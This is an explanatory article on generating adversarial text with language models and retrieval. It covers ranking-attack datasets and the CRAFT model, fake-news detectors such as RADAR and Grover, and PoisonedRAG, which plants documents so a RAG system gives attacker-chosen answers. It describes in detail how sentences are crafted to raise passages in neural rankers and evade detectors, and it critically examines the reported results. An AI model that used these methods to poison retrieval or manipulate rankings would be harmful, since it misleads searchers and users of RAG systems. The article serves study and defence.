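# Generating adversarial text with language models and retrieval, for attack and for defence

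## Language models, retrieval and adversarial text

Adversarial text is written or altered to make a system or a reader misjudge it. For example, a shop owner might add a sentence that raises a web page's search ranking without making the page answer the searcher's question any better. A propagandist might change one fact in a true news story and still get it past fact-checking software. Other examples are fraudulent emails reworded to evade a spam filter and machine-written essays edited to look like a person's work. Early search engines relied heavily on counting words, so spammers stuffed their pages with popular search terms, and fairly simple filters caught many of them. Language models have made it easy to write fluent adversarial text, and a program can now test every variant on the system the attacker wants to fool.

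A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues whatever text a user gives it. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and using a sampling rule to pick one of the more likely ones. Developers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

Retrieval means searching a collection for the passages most relevant to a query and adding them to the model's input. Most modern retrievers convert the query and every passage into long lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar topics, and return the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. Generating text with those passages in the input is called retrieval-conditioned generation, or more commonly retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It allows a model to write about events that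 happened after its training ended.

The target system, meaning the system under attack, is usually a ranker, a detector or a safety filter. A ranker scores each document for a search query and sorts the documents by score. A document's rank depends only on how many others score higher, so an attacker can move it up by raising its score, without changing the competing documents. A detector labels a text, for example as real or fake, or as human-written or machine-written. These two distinctions are separate, since people and machines can both write true or false stories. A safety filter checks requests sent to a language model, or the model's answers, for misuse.

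### Five steps and a fork

The general method is simple enough to fit in a list. The language model that writes the adversarial text is the generator.

1. The attacker, or a researcher playing the attacker, starts from a seed text or a goal. The seeds in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (2024), for instance, are 431 real stories from NBC News. A goal might be to get one particular page into the top ten for one particular search.
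2. A retriever fetches related passages. For a web page these could be the pages that already rank highest, and for a news story, other coverage of the same events.
3. The generator writes one or more candidates with the seed and the passages in its input.
4. The researcher runs each candidate through the target system and records what comes out, whether a rank, a score or a label.
5. The successes go into a file, the results go back into the generator's input, and another round begins.

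In symbols:

$$x' = G(x, c, f)$$

where $x$ is the seed, $c$ the retrieved passages, $f$ the feedback from earlier rounds and $x'$ the new text. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, use nearly this notation for a fake-news detector that trains against its own generator. They list written criticism and examples of earlier successes as separate inputs, and $f$ covers both. In the first round $f$ is empty.

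Retrieved passages are normally used to keep a language model accurate. Ma and colleagues instead give them to the generator as samples of journalistic style and plausible detail and instruct it to change the facts, so the false story looks normal.

A detector that returns only a score, such as 0.12, doesn't show which sentence gave the fake away, so Ma and colleagues add written criticism. In *Datasets for Supervised Adversarial Attacks on Neural Rankers*, Khosrojerdi, Bigdeli and colleagues use only the ranker's output as feedback. They show the generator the sentences that have raised the page's ranking most so far and ask for better ones. This requires only black-box access, meaning that the attacker can see a system's outputs but not its internals, but it takes many queries. A commercial search engine may limit or charge for repeated queries, so a loop that runs smoothly against a ranker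 on a researcher's own machine could be slow or expensive against a real search engine.

Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, get around this by querying the ranker in advance. They fine-tune a language model on examples collected from the loop, and the model then writes its attack in a single pass without querying the ranker again. The collected examples can also be labelled as attacks and mixed with honest texts to train a detector. *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (2023) assembled data for that purpose from existing attacks on rankers, keeping only the altered documents that the ranker placed above their originals.

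Adversarial training combines attack and defence by training the detector on attacks made to fool it, often in alternating rounds with the attacker. In RADAR, the generator learns only from its clear successes, while the detector trains on all the fake texts from each round, including those it already caught.

A file of adversarial examples is dual-use, meaning it can serve both harmful and protective ends, depending on which model somebody trains with it. Defence is the harder use, because an attacker needs text that works on one target now, while a defender needs a detector that also holds up against attackers whose writing was never in its training set. This property is called transfer, and attacks can also transfer to targets they were not built on. How much a file of attacks helps defenders therefore depends a good deal on how well detectors transfer, which only experiments can show.

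### Retrieval as the tool, retrieval as the victim

Much of the security literature on RAG instead concerns attacks on the retrieval system itself. An attacker plants false documents in the collection that the system searches, and an innocent user gets a wrong answer.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) is the standard example. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then writes a few texts so that the retriever fetches them for that question and the language model, given them as input, gives the false answer. Planting five texts per question among about 2.7 million clean ones produced the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions on one standard question set. The black-box attacker cannot query the retriever or the model, so the attack has no feedback loop of the kind described above. The attacker may well use a language model to write the planted texts, but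 the retriever is part of the victim's system.

Attacks on rankers are a borderline case, because the attacker both uses search for research and targets it. Bigdeli and colleagues distinguish corpus poisoning, which adds junk or misleading documents to degrade results across a collection, from query-targeted attacks, which raise the rank of one chosen page for a given query. In the ranking attacks by Khosrojerdi and by Bigdeli, the pages retrieved for the generator are genuine search results, and the attacker adds a sentence to the page they want to promote.

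*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, only partly helps to classify these attacks. It treats evasion (giving a finished system an input that it misjudges), data poisoning (tampering with what a system learns from) and misuse of generative models as separate categories. Fooling a detector or a ranker is evasion. PoisonedRAG is harder to classify because it leaves the training data alone and corrupts the documents that the system retrieves from.

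### Two measures that can disagree

In this invented example, a detector scores ten news stories from 0 (surely fake) to 1 (surely real) and labels any story above 0.5 as real.

| Stories | Detector's scores |
|---|---|
| Five real | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 |
| Five fake | 0.70, 0.45, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. One of the five fakes, the one scored 0.70, passes as real, so the rate is 20%. Accuracy is the share of all ten stories that the detector labels correctly. The detector also wrongly rejects the real story scored 0.40, so it gets eight of the ten right, an accuracy of 80%.

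ROC-AUC does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that the detector scores a random real item above a random fake one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Five real and five fake stories make 25 pairs, and the real story scores higher in 22 of them. In the other three, the real story at 0.60 scores below the fake at 0.70, and the real story at 0.40 scores below the fakes at 0.70 and 0.45. The ROC-AUC is therefore 22/25, or 88%.

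If the attacker rewords the fake at 0.45 until it scores 0.55, two fakes in five get through and the attack success rate doubles to 40%. ROC-AUC stays at 88%, because the reworded story still scores between the real ones at 0.40 and 0.60. A detector can therefore let through more fakes with no change in its ROC-AUC.

Attack success rates from different studies are not comparable, because each study defines success in its own way. Ma and colleagues count an attack as successful when the detector's probability that the story is real exceeds 0.5. Khosrojerdi and colleagues count any improvement in rank, so moving a page from 90th to 89th place counts as much as moving it to 3rd, though they also report how many pages reach the top ten and the top fifty. Zou and colleagues count the questions that get the attacker's answer. When researchers have discarded failed attempts, a success rate close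 to 100% on the remaining examples is little evidence of how well the generator works, and the number of attempts needed to collect those examples is more informative.

### Where the method came from

The contest between a forger and a detective entered machine learning with Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who compared it to counterfeiters and police. Their generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a fake sample, usually an image, and their discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a sample is real. The two train against each other on one quantity:

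$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

$D$ raises the objective by giving real samples high probabilities and fakes low ones, and $G$ lowers it by producing fakes that $D$ gives high probabilities. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that at the optimum the fakes have the same distribution as the real data and $D$ outputs one half for every sample.

Training a generator against a discriminator works better for images than for text. The generator learns from the discriminator's gradients, which indicate how a slight change in the output would change the score, but words, unlike pixels, can't be changed slightly. Workarounds using reinforcement learning tended to be unstable. Ma and colleagues give this as their reason for keeping the competition but returning the detector's verdict to the generator as written criticism.

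*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a language model trained on 120 gigabytes of news articles to write a whole article matching a given outlet, date and headline. Paid raters scored propaganda for trustworthiness on a scale up to 3, giving 2.19 to the human originals and 2.42 to Grover's rewritten versions. The researchers then adapted Grover to detect machine-written articles, training it on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people. They concluded that "the best defense against Grover turns out to be Grover itself", because this detector reached 92% accuracy against the largest Grover, compared with 70% for the best detector not built on Grover.

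Grover's advantage is real, but the headline gap overstates it because the 92% detector had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and its rivals had at most 355 million. Among detectors with 355 million parameters, Grover scored 79.5% against the largest generator and the best rival scored 70.1%. At 124 million parameters, the scores were 71.3% and 67.7%. Belonging to the same model family as the generator helped at both sizes, and larger detectors also did better.

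Zellers and colleagues offer a good explanation for the kinship effect. Their generator picked each token only from the most likely options, which together make up a share $p$ of the probability. The chance that a human writer uses only such options for $n$ tokens is roughly $p^n$. With $p$ at 0.96 and 100 tokens, that is under 2%, and it falls towards zero in longer texts. A lack of unlikely tokens is therefore a sign of generated text, and a detector that computes nearly the same probabilities as the generator is best placed to notice it.

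Such a detector recognises a style of word choice and does not check facts, a limit that Zellers and colleagues acknowledge. It also depends on having samples from the attacker it is meant to detect. When it was trained on only 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover, accuracy stayed near 50%, which is no better than chance. Adding articles from a smaller Grover to the training set raised accuracy to about 78%.

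Partly because of this finding, the team released the models to researchers. Zellers and colleagues argued that if generators stay private, defenders lose their best detectors, while a determined propagandist could train an equivalent of the largest Grover for about $25,000. Rowan Zellers wrote in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that the smaller versions were open to anyone and the largest went to more than 30 research teams that had applied for it. In September 2019 the team dropped the application form. They wrote in the notes to their *code for Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) that other large models were public by then and that they saw little harm in a full release.

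Grover wrote from a headline and what it had learned in training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) added the retrieved passages, the $c$ in the formula, by joining a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. The combined system and the plain language model both wrote quiz questions in the style of the television show *Jeopardy!*. Human judges compared 452 pairs and found the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of them and the plain model more factual in 7.1%.

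Lewis and colleagues could update what the system wrote about by replacing its document collection, without retraining. In one question set, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, so its output is not limited to what the passages say. A generator can borrow the tone and detail of current news coverage and still make false claims when asked to.

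## A dataset of sentences that raise a page's search ranking

Before 2025, researchers had very little training data that recorded attacks on search rankings along with how well each one worked, although such data should be easy to collect because it is unusually clear whether a page has climbed the list. Khosrojerdi and colleagues built a dataset of 10,000 pairs of a search query and a passage of web text. For each pair, it gives the passage with one added sentence, the position of that sentence and the number of places the passage gained.

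### The attacks that came before

Earlier attacks run a separate search for each page to find changes that raise its ranking. PRADA replaces up to 20 words of the page with near-synonyms. Brittle-BERT and PAT add up to 12 words at the start. IDEM has a small language model write up to 500 short linking sentences and inserts the one that best balances relevance and fluency. *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) turns the page's own sentences into lists of numbers, moves them towards the query's list and converts them back into words.

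In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli and colleagues give the example of a passage about tax on a salary from a religious congregation. It started in 72nd place for a query about how to fill out an income tax return. IDEM raised it to 60th with a short, repetitive phrase, and EMPRA to 25th with a longer fragment that names tax forms.

All of these methods need to estimate how the target ranker will score a change. Usually the attacker sends queries to the target, records the rankings and trains a private copy to reproduce them, as in *Order-Disorder* (2022), which introduced PAT. These copies vary a lot in quality. On a scale where 100 means that the right passage always comes first, the target ranker in the EMPRA experiments scored 39.5. A copy trained on 6,837 queries scored 37.0, and one trained on 200 queries scored 23.0, not far above the 18.4 of plain word matching. An attacker who can't query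 the target has to use a general-purpose relevance model trained on other data.

These attacks are unsupervised. Each run searches for words that the stand-in scores highly, without using anything from earlier runs. Khosrojerdi and colleagues wanted labelled examples so that a model could learn what a successful sentence looks like from a few thousand past successes.

Labelled attacks existed before 2025, but researchers had made them for defence. *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* provides queries, original documents and altered documents for detection, but deliberately omits all scores and ranks. The data can train a detector but can't be used to tell strong attacks from weak ones. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a survey by Liu and colleagues (2024), also lists ASRC, a collection of documents that people altered by hand to test defences. The new dataset adds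 the measured change in rank, and its generator is given the top search results when it writes.

### From a query to an added sentence

The construction follows the five-step method and uses Qwen3 32B, an open language model from Alibaba, as the generator. The target is MiniLM, a small public ranker. It is a cross-encoder, which means it reads the query and one passage together and returns a relevance score.

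Suppose a passage ranks 72nd for some query. The generator receives the query, the passage, and the five passages that the ranker places highest for that query, and it writes a batch of candidate sentences. A program then inserts each candidate into the passage, at the start or at a later sentence boundary, without changing the original words, and the ranker scores the new version. If the passage reaches the top ten, the loop stops. Otherwise the program picks the sentences that raised it most at that insertion point and returns them to the generator to improve on, for up to five rounds.

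In Bigdeli and colleagues' algorithm in *Led to Mislead*, later rounds use the best sentences from earlier rounds instead of the five top documents. Retrieval therefore shapes the first drafts, and feedback from the ranker shapes the rest. Neither team ran the loop without the retrieved documents, so it is unclear how much those documents contribute.

The rank itself is a count:

$$\operatorname{rank}(q,d)=\sum_{d'\in\mathcal{D}_q}\mathbb{1}\left[f(q,d')>f(q,d)\right]$$

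Here $\mathcal{D}_q$ is the list of candidate passages for the query $q$, $f$ is the ranker's score, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The sum is the number of passages that score higher than $d$. As written, the formula gives the top passage a rank of 0, but the reported places start at 1. A passage in 998th place has to overtake 988 others to reach the top ten.

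A sentence must meet three conditions to enter the dataset:

- **Fluency.** The passage still reads coherently with the sentence in it.
- **Indirect relevance.** The sentence is on the subject of the query but does not answer it, in symbols $s \not\models q$.
- **Better rank.** The passage moves up the list.

Indirect relevance is what makes this an attack, since a site owner who adds a real answer to a page has improved it.

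The checks are looser than the definitions. Khosrojerdi and colleagues meant to require a strictly better rank, but their formal rule also admits a passage whose rank stays the same, and about 15 of the 5,000 easier passages did not rise. *Led to Mislead* describes a coherence check that counts the key terms a sentence shares with the query and the top-ranked documents, allowing close equivalents, and rejects the sentence if there are fewer than five. This is a reasonable test of whether the sentence is on topic for the query, but it doesn't test whether the sentence fits the passage around it. A sentence full of the query's key terms is also probably more likely to answer the query.

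The researchers rely on their instructions to the generator to keep the sentences indirectly relevant, and they don't report how many broke this rule. Some may have, judging by CRAFT, the model that the same group later trained on this kind of data. For the query "what is oxycodone", CRAFT wrote a sentence identifying the drug as a prescribed opioid, which is a fair short answer.

### The Gold set

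The passages come from MS MARCO, a public collection of 8.8 million passages built from real queries to Microsoft's Bing search engine. Khosrojerdi and colleagues drew 1,000 queries at random. For each query, a word-matching program fetched 1,000 candidate passages and MiniLM ranked them. They then chose five easier targets from places 51 to 100, one from each group of ten, and five harder targets from places 996 to 1,000. Even the harder targets had ranked in the top 1,000 of 8.8 million passages because they shared words with the query, so a page on an unrelated subject might be harder still to raise.

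This gives 5,000 easier and 5,000 harder query-passage pairs. The Gold set keeps the best sentence for every pair, even when that sentence is poor.

| Gold set | Easier passages | Harder passages |
|---|---|---|
| Moved up at all | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Reached the top 50 | 93.1% | 49.4% |
| Reached the top ten | 62.2% | 29.1% |
| Mean gain in places | 59.2 | 781.1 |
| Perplexity, before and after | 37.3, 42.4 | 51.4, 67.4 |
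| Acceptability, before and after | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.72, 0.72 |

The first row is nearly useless as a measure of harm, because any rise counts as a success. The mean gain for harder passages can also mislead. A gain of 781 places would put an average passage at about 217th, but the 2,470 passages that reached the top 50 gained 983 places on average. The other 2,530 must then have gained about 584, which leaves them around 414th. Only about half of the harder attempts were therefore useful to an attacker.

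Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, here the old model GPT-2, and a lower figure means smoother text. Acceptability is the score of a classifier trained to tell well-formed sentences from malformed ones. Both measures changed little for the easier passages. For harder ones, perplexity rose by almost a third, as one might expect when a sentence has to connect a passage to a mostly unrelated query.

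The position of the added sentence seems to matter a great deal. The very beginning was the best place for 3,134 of the easier pairs, and 72.9% of those passages reached the top ten. For the 371 pairs where the best place was after the fourth sentence or later, only 22.4% did. But this is not a controlled comparison. Each pair is counted only under the position that suited it best, so a passage might be in the late group because nothing worked well on it anywhere. Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022) give better evidence in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, which introduced Brittle-BERT. They found that rankers built on the language model BERT rely heavily on the start of a document, and that a handful of added words can change its rank substantially.

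### Where the 100% comes from

The Diamond set keeps only the 3,110 pairs in which an easier passage reached the top ten and the 2,470 in which a harder one reached the top 50. *Led to Mislead* reports that these pairs come from 875 of the 1,000 queries, so for one query in eight the loop raised none of the ten passages that far.

Khosrojerdi and colleagues then compare Diamond with the five earlier attacks and report that it performs best, with 100% of easier passages in the top ten against 87.9% for EMPRA and 82.4% for IDEM. The 100% is true by definition, because the set includes only passages that reached the top ten.

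The counts show that Diamond consists of the Gold passages that ranked high enough. Of the 5,000 easier passages in Gold, 62.2% reached the top ten, which is 3,110 passages, exactly the size of the easier part of Diamond. Of the 5,000 harder passages, 49.4% reached the top 50, which is 2,470, exactly the size of the harder part. The share of harder passages in the top ten doubles from 29.1% in Gold to 58.9% in Diamond because the same 1,455 or so passages are divided by 2,470 instead of 5,000.

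A fair comparison would run every method on every passage. The EMPRA study comes close because it uses the same design, the same ranker and 1,000 queries from the same collection, and Amin Bigdeli is a lead researcher on both projects. The unmodified easier passages have an average perplexity of 37.3 in both papers, so the samples are probably identical or nearly so.

| Share of easier passages reaching the top ten | All passages, general-purpose stand-in | All passages, stand-in trained on the target | Diamond passages only |
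|---|---|---|---|
| EMPRA | 74.3% | 95.6% | 87.9% |
| IDEM | 65.3% | 87.4% | 82.4% |
| Brittle-BERT | 43.4% | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| PAT | 2.7% | 30.6% | 3.5% |
| PRADA | 1.9% | 3.5% | 2.6% |

The loop queries the target itself, so it needs no stand-in. Its figure for all passages is 62.2%, lower than IDEM's and EMPRA's with any stand-in they use. Even the crude trick of pasting the query at the start of the passage did better, putting 86.9% of the easier passages in the top ten. Asking GPT-4 once to rewrite each passage, with no retrieval or feedback, gave 65.0%, though it changed much of the original wording. The loop also did worse than EMPRA on harder passages, getting 29.1% into the top ten, compared with 35.1% for EMPRA with a general-purpose stand-in and 64.9% with a trained one.

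The choice of passages also helps the earlier attacks, because passages that the loop could lift are easier for every method. Khosrojerdi and colleagues do not name the stand-in model they gave each method, but PAT's 3.5% on Diamond is close to its 2.7% with a general-purpose model and far from its 30.6% with a trained copy. The first column is therefore very likely the right one to compare with the last, and in that comparison every method does better on the Diamond passages than on the full set. In *Led to Mislead*, by contrast, 125 of the 200 test queries had contributed nothing to Diamond, and EMPRA got only 43.5% of the easier passages into the top ten.

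If the two papers did use the same passages and settings, we can estimate how many of EMPRA's successes the filter leaves out. EMPRA would have lifted about 3,715 of the 5,000 easier passages into the top ten, and about 2,734 of those are in Diamond. The loop would have failed on the other 981, which are about half of its 1,890 failures. This estimate is rough, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the new method has the broader coverage.

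The loop may have a lower success rate because its rules are stricter and its attack is subtler. Pasting in the query breaks the condition of indirect relevance, which the earlier attacks did not have to meet. EMPRA's passages also scored lower on the acceptability classifier. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli and colleagues measured an average of 0.6 for EMPRA's passages and 0.7 for IDEM's, against 0.8 for the originals, whereas Gold's scores hardly changed. Testing this explanation would require counting how many of each method's sentences leave the query unanswered, which neither team has done.

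Diamond is still a reasonable training set, since discarding failures is sensible when the goal is to teach a model what success looks like. But the 62.2% from Gold is the right figure for comparisons with rival methods.

### Search engines, readers and detectors

The queries and passages came from Bing, but Khosrojerdi and colleagues never tested an altered page on a live search engine. They attacked one small model that reorders 1,000 short passages by their text alone, whereas a commercial engine can also use links between pages, a site's reputation and spam filters. A full web page is much longer than an MS MARCO passage, so one added sentence would be a smaller part of what the ranker reads and might have less effect. The experiments alter one passage at a time and leave the other 999 unchanged. On a competitive search, several site owners could use the same method, and their pages could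 not all reach the top ten.

Khosrojerdi and colleagues also do not report the total number of queries the attack needs per passage, which an attacker facing a commercial search engine would most want to know. The loop can run five rounds at every insertion point, so a passage with five such points could need 25 rounds, each with several candidates for the ranker to score.

No person read the sentences in Gold or Diamond either, and the claim that they are inconspicuous rests on perplexity and acceptability. The EMPRA study had two students from outside computer science judge whether each passage looked natural and rate its fluency from 1 to 5, without knowing which passages an attack had altered. Perplexity is a poor substitute for a reader. With the general-purpose stand-in, EMPRA's altered passages had a perplexity of 36.3, slightly lower than the originals' 37.3, perhaps because text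 that repeats the subject of a query is easy to predict, though a person might find the repetition odd.

Khosrojerdi and colleagues present the dataset as a resource for both attack modelling and defence, but they didn't train a detector or make a ranker more robust. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli and colleagues suggest three defences but build none of them: a classifier trained on such examples, a check for pages whose rank changes sharply when someone rewords the query or swaps the ranker, and further training that penalises a ranker for large jumps in rank after small edits.

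A classifier trained on this data could learn shortcuts. In both halves of Diamond, about 73% of the added sentences are at the start of the passage, so a detector could score well by flagging opening sentences, and an attacker could then evade it by putting the sentence elsewhere. All the sentences also come from one generator, Qwen3 32B. As the Grover experiments suggest, a detector trained on this file might learn Qwen's phrasing and miss the same attack written by another model or a person.

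## CRAFT, a model trained on the ranking attacks

Bigdeli and colleagues used the Diamond set to train language models that write ranking attacks, and they call this method CRAFT. They started from two open models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model that DeepSeek had adapted for reasoning and Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter QwQ. They named the trained models the Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 versions. The models get the same input as the loop's generator did in its first round and write a sentence to add to the passage.

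The Llama 3.3 version of CRAFT added an opening sentence to the passage about a congregation employee's taxes, which EMPRA had raised from 72nd place to 25th. The new sentence said that filling out an income tax return involves checking each section carefully, and the passage rose to 4th. AttChain, a newer rival in which a language model edits the page in five steps and keeps the edits that raise the ranker's score, got it to 17th. CRAFT's sentence repeats most of the words in the query and gives taxpayers no practical help. In tests by Bigdeli and colleagues, the altered passages passed spam and fluency checks about as often as ordinary passages did.

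### Copying successes, then comparing them with near misses

The first training stage is ordinary fine-tuning on sentences that worked. For each example, the training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$-\log \pi_\theta(s^* \mid q, C_q, d)$$

where $\pi_\theta(s^* \mid q, C_q, d)$ is the probability that the model writes the successful sentence $s^*$ when given the query $q$, the top-ranked passages $C_q$ and the passage $d$. The loss is zero if the model is certain to write that sentence, and it grows as the probability shrinks. The examples are all successes, so nothing in this stage separates the features that moved the passage from incidental habits of Qwen3 32B, which wrote the sentences.

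The second stage, direct preference optimisation, supplies the missing contrast. Bigdeli and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write several sentences for each training passage and ran every version through MiniLM, the ranker they were attacking. They then paired the sentence with the best rank inside the top ten, $s^+$, with the one that came closest without getting in, $s^-$. If five drafts put a passage in 3rd, 9th, 12th, 40th and 61st place, for example, the pair is the 3rd and the 12th. The draft in 61st place may simply be off topic, whereas the one in 12th probably resembles the winner in most respects, so the difference between them says more about what the ranker rewards. The loss for a pair is

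$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \pi_\theta(s^+) - \log \pi_\theta(s^-)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a difference counts. When the model is equally likely to write either sentence, the loss is 0.69. With $\beta$ at 1, it falls to 0.13 once the winner is about 7.4 times as likely as the near miss. (The usual form of this method also includes a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, which the printed formula leaves out.)

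Bigdeli and colleagues write that this stage raises ranks while preserving fluency and indirect relevance. But their algorithm chooses the winner of each pair by rank alone, so a sentence that answered the query outright would win if it ranked best. Fluency seems to have survived, judging by the acceptability scores, but Bigdeli and colleagues did not count how many of the trained models' sentences answer the query.

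### What the training adds

The test set has 200 MS MARCO queries that the models had not trained on, with five easier and five harder passages for each. These are the shares of passages that reached the top ten:

| Method | Easier passages | Harder passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 version, fine-tuning only | 25.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.3 version, both stages | 44.5% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 version, fine-tuning only | 22.8% | 8.0% |
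| Qwen3 version, both stages | 37.0% | 15.3% |
| EMPRA | 43.5% | 10.7% |
| AttChain | 34.5% | 12.2% |

The second stage raised every figure by more than 60%, and it more than doubled the Llama 3.3 version's success on harder passages. The amount of data mattered about as much. Bigdeli and colleagues trained the Qwen3 version on random parts of the full training set, which I estimate holds roughly 5,100 examples.

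With 40% of the training data, 11% of the easier passages reached the top ten, and with all of it, 37% did. The model trained on 40% of the data in both stages did worse than the one that was only fine-tuned on the full set. The gains slowed between 80% and 100% of the data, so a far larger training set might not help much.

The trained models also seem to have outperformed the loop that produced their training data. For the 125 test queries that contributed nothing to Diamond, the loop had lifted no easier passage into the top ten. The other 75 are a random draw from the 875 queries behind Diamond, which averaged about 3.6 successes each on easier passages, so the loop should have succeeded on about 267 of the 1,000 easier test passages, or 27%. Fine-tuning alone came close to that rate on both models, and the second stage well exceeded it. Even if the loop had succeeded on every easier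 passage for those 75 queries, its rate would be 37.5%, below the Llama 3.3 version's 44.5%. Part of the gain may come from looser rules, since the loop rejected sentences with fewer than five key terms and the published procedure for the trained model has no such check.

Bigdeli and colleagues did not test the two models on the same task without fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the 25.6% comes from fine-tuning and how much a capable model would achieve anyway. The same group's earlier study, *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025), also circulated as *Few-Shot Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models*, used no fine-tuning. A language model read a few misleading health documents written by people and then wrote new ones. When the examples came from unrelated questions, the new documents ranked above accurate ones about 90% of the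 time on average. That task is easier than CRAFT's, because the model can write a whole document to suit the query, while CRAFT has to leave a poorly matched passage as it is.

CRAFT outperforms its rivals mostly on the harder passages. Its one-point lead over EMPRA on the easier passages is not statistically significant. The pattern was the same on two other public sets of web queries, the 2019 and 2020 TREC Deep Learning tracks. In 2019, for instance, the Llama 3.3 version of CRAFT put 79.5% of easier passages in the top ten, compared with 78.7% for EMPRA, and 56.9% of harder passages, compared with 44.2%. Nearly every method has a much higher success rate on these sets than on the MS MARCO test set, probably because the MS MARCO set contains so many queries on which the loop had failed.

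### Rankers outside the training

Bigdeli and colleagues also tested the altered passages on four rankers not used in training. DistilRoBERTa and ELECTRA are cross-encoders like MiniLM. Qwen3-Embedding compares embeddings of the query and the passage, as most retrievers do. RankZephyr is a language model with 7 billion parameters that ranks 20 passages at a time. For each ranker, the table gives the share of altered passages that reached the top ten on the MS MARCO test set, for the Llama 3.3 version of CRAFT and for the best rival method.

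| Ranker | CRAFT, easier | Best rival, easier | CRAFT, harder | Best rival, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (used in training) | 44.5% | 43.5% | 22.2% | 12.2% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 43.1% | 37.1% | 23.5% | 15.4% |
| ELECTRA | 43.1% | 42.9% | 17.0% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 27.6% | 23.2% | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| RankZephyr | 19.0% | 15.9% | 5.6% | 3.6% |

On easier passages, the attack worked almost as well against another cross-encoder. All three cross-encoders were trained on MS MARCO, so they may well share a weakness that comes from the data, and a ranker trained on different data would be a better test of transfer. The success rate fell by more than half against RankZephyr, although 62.2% of the easier passages still reached its top 50. Newer and larger language models may be harder to fool, but this experiment tested only one small model.

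### Does the finished model still need its victim?

The procedure Bigdeli and colleagues publish for using CRAFT's finished model consults the ranker at two stages, although they present the attack as querying its victim only during training, with the finished model "requiring no further access to the target system". The procedure first fetches the five top-ranked passages for the query. After the model has written several candidate sentences, the procedure adds each one at several places in the passage, has the ranker score every version and keeps the best.

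The first of these steps is easy, since anyone can run a search and read the results. The second relies on the feedback that training was supposed to replace, and it means the reported success rates are for the best of many drafts. If each passage got ten independent drafts, all with the same chance of reaching the top ten, a 5.7% chance per draft would be enough to produce the 44.5% in the table. Drafts for the same passage resemble each other, so the true figure for a single draft is probably higher than 5.7%, but it could still be far below 44.5%.

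A more charitable reading is that the attacker scores the drafts on their own machine with a public ranker such as MiniLM and never queries the target. The transfer tests would measure this if MiniLM picked the winning sentences. Bigdeli and colleagues don't state which ranker made the choice, but they describe the tests as run on documents that CRAFT had already generated, which suggests it was MiniLM. If so, the claim holds in a weaker form, and an attacker with no access to the target could expect about 43% on a similar ranker and 19% on one like RankZephyr. A test with one draft per passage and no scoring would show what the model can do by itself.

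Training CRAFT requires a ranker that can score many thousands of altered passages on demand, but a live search engine must index a changed page before giving it a new rank. An attacker targeting a commercial engine would therefore have to train on a substitute ranker and hope that the attack transfers, much as users of EMPRA or PAT already do.

### Why some passages did not rise

Bigdeli and colleagues looked at 200 failures of the Llama 3.3 version: 100 easier passages that missed the top ten and 100 harder ones that missed the top 50. A language model read each query with the passage before and after the change and suggested why the attack failed. A second step merged the suggestions into six categories.

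The most common reason on easier passages was redundancy, with 40 cases in which the added sentence repeated what the passage already said. Another 24 sentences were on the wrong topic. On harder passages, 67 sentences were on the wrong topic and only 5 were redundant. This is plausible because a passage in 60th place often covers the subject of the query already, so another sentence on it adds little, while a passage in 998th place may have nothing to do with the query. In an example from one of the smaller categories, "straddle" meant a gymnastics position in the passage and a financial trade in the added sentence.

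But these explanations are guesses made after the fact. The language model was asked to explain only failed attacks, so we can't tell whether redundant sentences are rarer in successful ones. The labels can also be imprecise. Bigdeli and colleagues define the wrong-topic category as a sentence that drifts to a related subject, but in their example the added sentence, about the length of a day on Venus, fits the query. The passage, about how long disability hearings take, does not, and it is hard to see what single sentence could have helped.

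### Three defences that the CRAFT study leaves untested

The first defence Bigdeli and colleagues propose is a classifier trained on attacks like CRAFT's to detect statistical traces that remain even in fluent text. Evidence from older attacks is discouraging, because the classifiers in *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* were good at detecting the kinds of attack they were trained on but poor at detecting other kinds.

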